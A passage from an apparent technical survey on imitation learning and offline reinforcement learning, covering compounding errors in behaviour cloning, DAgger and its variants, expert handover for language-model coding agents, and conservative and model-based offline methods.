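$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|, \qquad \rho<1$$

so the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. They require this of the system on its own and also of the system under the expert's control. Even so, they construct a family of problems in which the error on the expert's states can be as small as about $\epsilon_n$, but any simple policy can have an error in operation of at least

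$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here, a simple policy is one that has no memory, chooses an average action that varies smoothly with the state, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state. $L$ limits how sharply the average action can change with the state, $M$ limits how sharply its slope can change, and $C_2$ is a constant. $1.05^T$ is about 130 at $T = 100$ steps and about 17,000 at $T = 200$.

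The proof resembles the delivery robot example, in which two worlds produce identical logs. Two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe the state near rest, and the demonstrations there vary only in $y$. The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert. Both experts act identically along $y$, so the demonstrations look the same in either system.

Close to rest, a smooth policy that copies the demonstrations responds to a small deviation in $x$ with roughly $a$ times $x$, for some number $a$. In one instance of the construction, each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.25 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.9375$ in the second. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in the second only if $a$ is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap, so the deviation grows in at least one of the systems whatever value the learner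 chooses.

Both systems would settle if the learner did nothing. In the first one, movement in $y$ naturally pulls $x$ back, but the demonstrated action cancels that pull. Copying the expert therefore removes the damping without supplying the expert's own correction for $x$. Doing nothing is a large imitation error in the demonstrated states, so the learner can't avoid the problem that way.

The initial deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The demonstrations determine the curve only approximately, and the learner's error there pushes $x$ slightly away from zero.

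The bound depends only on the kind of policy that training produces, so it covers both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. It relies on the learner not knowing the system's dynamics, because a learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system.

The problem is worse if the system is unstable without the expert's control. For a family of such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows as $2^T$ over a task of $T$ steps, up to a fixed cap, provided the state has enough dimensions for a task of that length. No policy avoids this growth, even one with memory, randomness or abrupt changes. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 after ten steps.

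The escape is in the data. If the expert's states are well spread, meaning roughly that they have a smooth probability density that covers small deviations in every direction, plain cloning with smooth policies works. The error in operation is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{T\,C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\left(\text{error on the expert's states} + \sqrt{\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of the data at the fringes of the well-covered region, and the constant depends on the number of dimensions and the smoothness of the policies. This holds even for systems that are unstable without the expert, as long as the expert stabilises them. Random noise added to the expert's actions can produce such data if the actions can move the system in every direction. A slightly unsteady demonstrator who keeps correcting himself may therefore be a better teacher than a flawless one, which is ALVINN's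 problem again.

### Diffusion policies and action chunks

Policies that are not simple can sometimes hedge between the two systems. In an example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the deviation is a single number $x$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $\rho$ in one system and by $-\rho$ in the other, then adds the action. The learner knows $\rho$ but not the sign. If $\rho = 1.1$, a policy that alternates between the actions $-1.1x$ and $+1.1x$ cancels the deviation exactly within two steps, whichever sign is right, and the deviation never exceeds 2.2 times its starting size.

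A policy can also choose between the two actions at random. Each step then has a one-half chance of ending the deviation and otherwise multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, the deviation has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still growing, but in that case it would be more than 2,600 times its original size. This tradeoff is good for average error but less attractive under a constraint that forbids rare large excursions.

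Robotics engineers already use two kinds of policy that fall outside the simple class. A diffusion policy generates an action by refining random noise in stages, so its randomness can depend on the state. An action-chunking policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before it observes the state again.

To compare them, Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a slightly milder, four-dimensional version of the stable system from their proof. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations with five different seeds, then ran each trained policy from 16 starting points for up to 32 steps. Plain cloning with squared error drifted badly, and its cost in operation rose during training even as its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better. Predicting chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further and prevented exponential error growth,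 which the researchers attribute to the system's own stability. The policy does not react to deviations during a chunk, so it cannot amplify them.

Random actions and no action caused larger deviations at first, but these did not build up and ended smaller than those of every learned policy. This result is strange for an imitation benchmark and reflects the system's origin in a worst-case proof. The simulation supports the explanation of why chunking can help, but it gives little evidence of how often real robots have this problem. Chunking would not benefit in the same way from a system that is unstable on its own. It also delays reactions. At twenty decisions a second, a policy that executes actions in chunks of eight ignores anything new for the 0.4 seconds each chunk lasts.

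### Why the results are compatible

These theorems measure error differently and make different assumptions about the expert, the policy and the system.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with task length $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Known probability of a wrong action in the expert's states | At most $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert among the candidates, shared parameters, log loss | None if total reward is bounded; linear if every step earns reward |
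| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Continuous actions, simple policy, unknown dynamics | $1.05^T$ in the worst case, up to a cap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system | Continuous actions, any policy, unknown dynamics | $2^T$ in the worst case, up to a cap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread-out data | Expert stabilises the system, smooth policies | Linear |

The quadratic bound still holds when errors grow exponentially. It depends on the probability of a wrong action, which is close to 1 with continuous actions because the policy almost never matches the expert exactly. The bound is then about $T^2$, which is more than the largest possible cost. The exponential growth is in the size of the error, which starts out tiny. Rounding actions to a grid would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

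The exponential results are also worst-case results, so they prove that some harmless-looking systems are very hard to imitate, but not that most are. Walker2d has continuous actions, yet policies cloned from its demonstrations did not get worse over longer runs. For a particular robot, it matters in practice whether the demonstrations include small deviations and the expert's corrections, and whether the robot settles by itself when the policy makes a mistake.

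### Easy, hard and intermediate cases

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert visits every state the learner will reach. A problem is easy if the learner can represent the expert, because enough data and a flexible enough network will drive the error towards zero. It is hard if the learner cannot represent the expert and will reach some states that never appear in the demonstrations. In the worst case, the learner then cannot avoid compounding errors unless the expert gives further help.

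In between is what they call the Goldilocks regime. The learner cannot copy the expert perfectly, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so the density ratio between the learner's states and the expert's never exceeds some number $C$. If one wrong action costs at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost of cloning is at most

$$\min\left(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon\right)$$

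With $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 1$ and $C = 50$, this is 50 instead of 1,000, the maximum possible. Spencer and colleagues also propose a family of algorithms, ALICE, that can remove the factor $C$. One version runs the learner in a simulator to find out which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the demonstrations from those states. It needs no new labels from the expert, but reweighting can't help in states that have no demonstrations.

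The same limit applies to a related problem, also called covariate shift. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) deals with demonstrations that misrepresent the expert's own habits, for instance because cameras record more often in one room than in another. Its method trains the policy against an unfavourable reweighting of the data. This shift is present before the learner takes any action, so it can occur without closed-loop shift.

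Standard benchmarks mostly fall in the easy regime. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven common control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and in nearly every case the clone scored within the expert's margin of error. On Walker2d, the clone averaged 5,349 points against the expert's 5,496. The weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 against 4,186, with very large variation between runs. When they repeated experiments in which others had reported poor cloning, they got reasonable results by optimising better and using different networks. Good scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that cloning will work for a human demonstrator whose behaviour the network cannot fully represent.

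### Policies that copy their own last action

Some cloned policies fail by repeating a mistaken action, which looks different from drifting off the road. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers brake for many consecutive steps, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the network learns to rely on it. When the network drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the next input, which causes it to brake again. Earlier researchers had seen similar patterns with steering and speed.

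Suppose a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every 100 steps. A policy that ignores the road and repeats the previous action is right on 99% of the recorded steps, but when it drives, it repeats its first action forever. The previous action in the recording carried information about the road because the human had chosen it while looking at the road, whereas the previous action during driving is only the policy's own last output.

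De Haan and colleagues argued in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that such a policy has mistaken a correlate of the expert's decision for its cause. They pointed out that giving a learner more information, such as its history, can make it perform worse when deployed. Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis because they found no hidden variable that influenced both the inputs and the expert's action in the experiments at issue. They argue that cloning would have learned the right rule from unlimited data that covered every situation, so they blame the failure on limited data or an unsuitable model, made worse by covariate shift. They accept that a real hidden cause would cause failure even with unlimited data.

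Under the definitions used here, copying is better seen as an additional cause than a competing one. If the state includes the previous action, having just braked on a clear road is a state that the human rarely produced and that the policy reaches through its own mistake, which is closed-loop distribution shift. But the shift does not explain why the network relied on the previous action more than on the traffic light. Hiding the previous action from the network is an obvious but imperfect test, because the car's speed reveals much the same information and a policy may need its history to drive smoothly.

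The remedy depends on which diagnosis is right. If the network could see everything the driver reacted to, recordings with more frequent switches between braking and accelerating should teach it to watch the light. If the driver braked for something outside the camera's view, more recordings of the same kind will not help.

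## Collecting corrections in the states the learner reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects examples of recovering from mistakes, which a careful driver never demonstrates. It lets the partly trained policy drive and asks the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the algorithm, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

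### The DAgger loop

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy runs in the real system or a simulator.
3. For every state it visited, the expert supplies the action he would have taken there.
4. These labelled states join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The algorithm returns the policy that agrees best with the expert in the states it reaches itself.

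In the three-state road example, when a rollout first drifts to the edge, the expert labels that state "steer back", and the next policy can learn from that example. The policy's actions determine which states go into the data, but they are never used as labels.

The expert can also share control with the policy during step 2, choosing each action with a probability that shrinks from round to round. Early policies make many mistakes, and without this help they can fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

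### Why the error can grow linearly

Each new policy visits different states, so there is no fixed distribution to train for. Ross and colleagues handle this by treating the rounds as an online learning problem, in which the learner must commit to a policy before finding out how it will be scored. The score in round $i$ is the average disagreement with the expert in the states that the round's own policy $\pi_i$ visits:

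$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average score approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex. The left side is the average of $\ell_i(\pi_i)$, each policy's error in the states it visits. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its error in its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. Behaviour cloning gives no such guarantee, because it controls the error only in the expert's states.

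It remains to turn errors into cost. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in its own rollouts. Consider rollouts in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over for good. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the policy picks a different action at that step. As before, one such action costs at most $u$ when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up all $T$ possible handovers gives

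$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic bound for cloning at the same error rate. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because DAgger's error rate includes the awkward states that earlier policies reached. If the network can't represent what the expert does in those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds the algorithm runs.

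The bound also stays linear only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Steering back from the edge of a lane takes a few steps, so $u$ is small. If one wrong action leaves the car stuck on the verge, $u$ can be close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again, so DAgger's guarantee is weakest for mistakes that cannot be undone.

The theory also requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, which means thousands in this example. Deep networks don't generally satisfy the convexity condition. Later researchers have nevertheless extended the argument to fitting dynamics models.

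### A kart that stopped falling off

The original experiments needed far fewer rounds. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering labels on a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were so similar. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

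In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so a Mario controlled by the cloned policy often got stuck when he ended up right against one. DAgger added such positions to the training data, and its policy covered an average distance of about 2,980 in stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 long. Halving the expert's share of control each round, instead of removing the expert's control after the first round, raised the average slightly to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have stayed and generated thousands of nearly identical examples.

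Both experiments used linear models that could not fully represent their experts. This puts the problems outside the "easy" category in Spencer and colleagues' classification, so DAgger could improve performance substantially. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the only input that depended on the policy was its prediction of the previous letter. DAgger raised character accuracy to 85.5%, from 83.6% with ordinary supervised training.

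### Learning about danger by visiting it

The kart's falls did no damage because the game put it back in the middle of the track, but a real vehicle would have crashed. DAgger learns what to do in a dangerous state only after a policy has reached it. Even if the final policy is safe, DAgger can break the safety constraint repeatedly during training, which would fail a requirement that bans all violations.

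Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, measured this exposure in a simulated humanoid learning to walk. The policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the expert. Lost reward is only a rough measure of danger, but a humanoid that loses this much is probably falling over a lot.

Human experts also find the labelling difficult. If they only label, they have to steer a car that doesn't respond to them. If they share control with the learner, constant switching can make the system oscillate, as Wang and Kantor (2026) note in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*.

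One remedy is to let the expert decide when to intervene. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the system enters an unsafe state, demonstrates a recovery and then returns control to the policy. This is easier for people and usually works well, but the expert has to notice the problem in time. If a policy makes twenty decisions a second and the expert needs one second to react, the policy takes twenty more actions before the expert takes over. Intervening earlier is safer but yields fewer examples from the states where the policy goes wrong. Long interventions can also take the system far from the states the policy would have reached.

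An uncertainty test can automatically trigger a request for help, for example when several networks trained on the same data disagree. Its weakness is that it is itself a learned prediction. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a robot's path on staircases, together with a region that should contain the correct path a stated share of the time. The regions were about the right size on the training data but too small on test data, because the network had learned its uncertainty estimates from its errors on the demonstrations, which were small. A takeover test based on such estimates may therefore fail to call the expert in the states where the policy needs help. Dong and colleagues rescale the regions using held-out data, which works if the errors there resemble those in operation.

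### Disturbing the expert instead

Laskey and colleagues keep the expert, rather than the partly trained policy, in control throughout and add random noise to the expert's actions. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the expert demonstrates how to return.

The noise should resemble the mistakes the trained policy will make. DART estimates these by comparing the current policy's actions with the expert's along the demonstrations, then draws Gaussian noise with covariance

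$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the difference between the two actions, and it determines the direction of the noise. If the policy errs mostly in steering, most of the noise goes into steering. The number $\alpha$ sets the overall size of the noise. It is a guess at the final policy's expected total squared error, since that policy hasn't been trained yet.

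On simulated walking tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. On the humanoid, it reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%. When four people used it to train a real Toyota robot to push objects aside and grasp a target, it improved on cloning by an average of 62%. These results agree with the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues that cloning works when the expert's states are well spread. However, the method assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which is questionable for a person struggling with a twitching robot. Near a tight safety limit, the noise could also cause a violation before the expert can correct it.

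### Synthesising recoveries offline

A computer can also generate recovery examples near a recorded path without sending the robot there. Dong and colleagues combine neighbouring laser scans into a dense map and calculate what the sensor would have measured from a slightly different position. The label is the path the human took from the original position, expressed relative to the new one. The procedure is safe because it keeps the new positions within a set margin of the demonstration, but this also means it can't teach recovery from larger errors.

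Policy-Calibrated DAgger combines this idea with human takeover and DART's noise formula. Wang and Kantor start with a diffusion policy trained on 500 demonstrations. In each round, the policy runs and an expert intervenes when it is about to fail. The algorithm then adds artificial recoveries around the recorded interventions. A simple controller generates a smooth path from each displaced state back to the recording, so the expert never has to control a robot with noise added to its actions.

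To choose how far to displace the states, Wang and Kantor estimate the policy's error by computer. They find its direction by running the policy on recorded states and comparing its actions with what the expert did next. Its size is harder to measure, because a policy left alone may pass an obstacle on the other side and end up far from the expert without having made a mistake. They therefore take the expert's recorded actions, add part of the noise that a diffusion model normally starts from, and let the policy remove it. With little noise the result stays close to the expert, and with more noise it becomes the policy's own choice. They run these blends in a simulator and fit the steady deviation $x$ to

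$$x = \frac{W\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k(1-\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise fraction and $k$ is the strength of the expert's pull relative to the policy's. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, where the expert has no influence, the formula gives $W$, the estimated error of the policy alone. DART's $\alpha$ is then $T\|W\|^2$, with no guess required. But Wang and Kantor discard any run that diverges from the expert's path, so the estimate leaves out some of the errors that matter most for safety.

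They tested the method on a three-jointed arm moving in a plane and on a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever through a cluttered space. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Training data | Planar arm, round 1 | Planar arm, round 5 | Engine lever, round 1 | Engine lever, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 68.0 | – | 58.0 | – |
| With expert takeovers | 79.9 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
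| With takeovers and fixed noise (size 4) | 82.7 | 89.2 | – | – |
| With takeovers and calibrated noise | 82.0 | 89.3 | 68.8 | 63.4 |

On the planar arm, most of the improvement over cloning came with the takeovers. Calibrated noise added an average of 2.8 percentage points over takeovers alone. It performed within two points of the best fixed noise level, which the researchers could find only by trying several. The most useful noise level fell as the policy improved, from 8–16 times the typical movement per step in the first round to 2–4 times by the fourth.

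The lever results are less certain because they come from three repetitions, with standard errors of four to six points, and the advantage shrank in the second round. The expert was a planning program that could check whether the policy's next movements would cause a collision. A human supervisor can't check this in advance, so the experiments provide little evidence about how safe the data collection would be on a real robot.

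### Language-model agents that hand over mid-task

Software-engineering agents have a similar problem. These are language models that read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of turns, with their whole history as input. If an agent looks for a bug in the wrong file, every later decision is based on a history that a better agent wouldn't have produced.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far these histories diverge. They took two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned by cloning an expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted 10 problems, with 50 rollouts in all. At every turn, a separate network converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of ten such lists and compared student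 with expert using the Fréchet distance, which in its squared form is

$$\|\mu_S-\mu_E\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then continued to climb. The distance between different samples of the expert's own rollouts stayed very low. Ten points are too few to estimate a distribution in 4,096 dimensions, so the absolute values mean little, but the contrast with the expert baseline is informative. The measure also counts harmless differences of approach as drift.

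To correct the drift, Lauffer and colleagues have the student begin a task, then switch to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives a reformatted version of the student's history, is not told that another model wrote it, and works until the end. In one rollout, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns before the expert found and fixed it. A rollout enters the training data only if the finished code passes its tests, and the student trains only on the expert's part.

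Under DAgger, the expert would give one action at each state the student reaches, which leaves no finished solution to test. Letting the expert continue from that state produces one, but the later states then result partly from the expert's actions, so the no-regret guarantee no longer applies.

The larger student solved 39.0% of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified after training on a mix of 961 corrected rollouts and 961 full expert rollouts. It solved 23 fewer bugs after training on 2,000 expert rollouts alone. The relative improvement over plain imitation was 13% for the larger student and 14% for the smaller one. The best mix, which included 2,000 expert rollouts, reached 40.0%, up from 31.2% before this training.

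What the student trained on mattered as much as the handover. When the larger student also trained on its own part of each rollout, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, even though all those rollouts had ended in success. Some successful rollouts also repeated the same action many times, similar to the braking car that copies its last input, and leaving them in reduced the score to 36.4%. Later handovers seemed slightly better than early ones, at 32.6% against 31.0%, but on 500 problems a difference that small could easily be chance.

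These agents worked in isolated copies of a codebase, where a student's mistake wastes only computing time. It is therefore acceptable to let the student fail for 29 turns, which would be too dangerous with a car on a motorway.

### When every new state needs an image

*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes training on real roads as the most realistic option but an unsafe one. The alternative is simulation, where a policy that steers from camera images needs a new image for every state it reaches. A robot arm that observes only its joint angles is much easier to handle, because the displaced angles are the new observation. In a lever task that used both kinds of input, Wang and Kantor displaced the joint angles but kept the original camera image, so the two no longer quite matched.

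*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Karkus, Igl and colleagues for NVIDIA, classifies training methods by where the actions come from, how the environment responds, and how the policy learns from the result. The actions can come from the policy itself, as in DAgger, or from disturbed demonstrations, as in DART. The response can come from real driving, a conventional simulator or a learned world model. The policy can then imitate an expert, learn from rewards or do both.

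Letting the policy drive freely produces the most relevant mistakes, but it takes the car further from the recorded route, where a renderer has less real footage to work from. Disturbed demonstrations stay close to the recording, so they are easier to render, but they may miss the mistakes this particular policy makes. *RAD* (2025) argues that simulators built on game engines don't produce realistic enough sensor data, and instead reconstructs scenes from real recordings. Any remaining difference between rendered and real images is another shift between training and use, and more closed-loop training in the same simulator cannot remove it.

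Rendering also adds a lot of computation to each correction. Recorded video can be reused across training runs, but a new policy reaches new states, which need new images. At twenty steps a second with six cameras, one hour of simulated driving requires 432,000 images, so it helps to get more training out of each rollout. *RoaD* (2025) uses expert guidance to steer the policy's rollouts towards good driving, then reuses them as demonstrations. It reports needing orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

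DAgger needs an expert who can label the learner's states with the right action during training, which the driver in an old recording can't do. The comma.ai simulators instead use a model that steers back to where the driver ended up, and Goff and colleagues have used policies trained this way in a real driver-assistance system. This model can label any state the simulator can render. But it learned from the same recordings, so its labels are least reliable in the states furthest from them, where the policy has the most to learn.

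## Improving a policy from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the behaviour policy using only that policy's logged states, actions, rewards and costs, without an expert to consult. The new policy has to act differently in some states, but there is no way to test during training whether those different actions help.

A policy can do better than the recordings in its dataset by combining good parts of different ones. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) illustrates this with a shortest-path problem. Suppose one recorded trip goes straight from A to B and then wanders, while another wanders to B and then goes straight to C. A policy can join the two direct halves into a route that no recorded trip took, and the dataset contains the reward for every step of that route. Problems arise when a policy relies on steps that the dataset doesn't contain.

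### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Many offline methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step, training moves this value towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Both states, $s$ and $s'$, come from the dataset, but the maximum runs over all actions, including those nobody tried in $s'$. The network's value estimates for those untried actions are extrapolations. The maximum tends to select estimates that are too high, and the update passes them back to the previous step.

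Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and the estimates for ten untried actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 1.5 on average. If a similar error occurs in every state, the errors add up to about 150 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try the overrated action and the low return would correct the estimate, but offline learning collects no new data that could correct it.

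In a simulated maze, Jeen found that predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and poorer, although the resulting policies earned little reward. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward action from the data and asked for policies to reach two different goals. The standard method overvalued the missing actions, and its policies reached neither goal. A version that lowered the values of missing actions produced policies that reached both, so the remaining data was sufficient.

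Unfamiliar states cause a different failure. Levine and colleagues point out that this kind of training evaluates the policy and its values only in recorded states, so unfamiliar states do no harm until the policy runs. A method can therefore avoid overvaluing actions, produce sensible values throughout training, and still yield a policy that reaches unfamiliar states within seconds.

### Recorded actions can lead to unrecorded states

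A policy restricted to recorded actions does not necessarily stay in recorded states. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane is measured in whole units, and a distance of 6 is off the road. At each step, the driver steers one unit outwards with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the centre. Reaching distance 6 takes six outward steps in a row, which happens about once in 15 hours at twenty steps a second. In 83 minutes of recording (100,000 steps), the driver is at distance 3 about 90 times, at distance 4 about 9 times and at distance 5 about once, and probably never goes off the road.

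Steering outwards earns slightly more reward because it shortens a bend, so a new policy does it half the time. The driver also took every action the policy takes, but steered outwards only a fifth as often. The policy leaves the road after about six seconds on average, and its long-run share of time off the road is $5^6$, or about 16,000, times the driver's. A modest density ratio for each action thus becomes an enormous one for the states at the end of a long sequence.

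With unlimited data and a strict ban on unrecorded actions, the policy could reach only states that the driver could also reach. This offers little protection, because those include states she reaches once in 15 hours. With finite data, the ban also fails in states missing from the record. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the supported actions in a state as those whose recorded frequency there exceeds a small threshold. In an unrecorded state, no action is supported, so the ban permits none, but a neural network will still output one.

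### Staying close to the data and valuing it pessimistically

The simplest device is a penalty on divergence from the behaviour policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with value:

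$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. In the example, the probability of steering outward rises from 10% to 50% if that action looks better by $2.2\alpha$. The penalty averages over recorded states, so it does not directly restrict the policy in other states, much like the trust region in Constrained Policy Optimization.

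Another device corrects the values instead. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Minimising it lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The policy then chooses an unrecorded action only if it looks much better than the recorded ones.

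Implicit Q-learning, by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions with the asymmetric loss $|\omega - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, where $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. With $\omega = 0.7$, an action whose value is above $V(s)$ gets more than twice the weight of one equally far below it, so $V(s)$ ends up above the average value of the recorded actions, towards the highest.

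These devices reduce overvaluation in recorded states. None of them teaches the car what to do at distance 5.

### Penalising an uncertain model

Two methods from 2020 fit a dynamics model to the record and train the policy inside it. Rollouts in the model can leave the recorded states during training, so the methods can discourage unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

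$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Several networks each predict a spread for the next state and reward, and the uncertainty $u(s,a)$ is the largest of these spreads. If the penalty is at least as large as the harm that model error can do, a policy's return in the real system is at least as high as its return in the penalised model.

MOReL (Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning), by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends the rollout instead. It compares the predictions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ of several networks:

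$$\text{next state} = \begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } \max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\| > \text{threshold}\\[2pt] \text{the model's prediction} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In MOReL, an uncertain step sends the policy to HALT, a state that it cannot leave and that carries a large negative reward. Under MOPO, a high enough predicted reward can still outweigh the uncertainty. MOReL comes closer to banning uncertain steps, because the policy cannot earn later rewards to make up for one.

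Both methods depend on the networks' outputs showing where their predictions are unreliable. In the road example, all the networks might predict that the road continues beyond distance 5, and neither method would then discourage the policy from going there. A later experiment on "edge-of-reach" states also casts doubt on whether model error is the main problem that such penalties correct. A further problem for safety is that uncertainty does not measure danger. MOPO penalises a harmless road because it is unfamiliar, but allows a well-documented crash if the reward is high enough, unless the reward accounts for the harm.

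### Steering back to covered states

A policy can also learn to return to the recorded states after leaving them. Hongchang Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method adds noise to recorded states, uses a dynamics model to predict the state that the policy's action would lead to, and trains the policy to make that next state resemble the recorded ones. In the road example, the policy would train on returning from distance 5 even though the driver almost never did. Yixiu Mao and colleagues (2024) later made the correction favour recorded states with high value, since the policy could otherwise return to a bad one.

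The idea resembles the artificial recoveries in Policy-Calibrated DAgger, but uses the model instead of the expert's labels. Like those recoveries, it works only near the data, because the noise produces only nearby states and the model becomes less reliable further away. A state covered by the data may still be unsafe, since datasets for offline safety research deliberately include violations.

### Estimating a cost limit from logs

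Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a limit $b$ on expected cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulation, which combines this limit with a bound on the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$.

The logs contain the behaviour policy's costs, but the limit applies to the new policy's. A common way to estimate these, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a cost value on the recorded steps with the new policy choosing the next action:

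$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a'), \quad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The estimated total cost is the average of $Q_C$ over the recorded starting states, with actions chosen by the new policy. In the road example, the danger enters this estimate only through the outward step at distance 5, for which the record probably has no data. The network extrapolates the value of $Q_C$ for that step, and the updates carry that value back to the starting states.

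Many methods use such an estimate to set the weight of cost against reward. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the combined reward as

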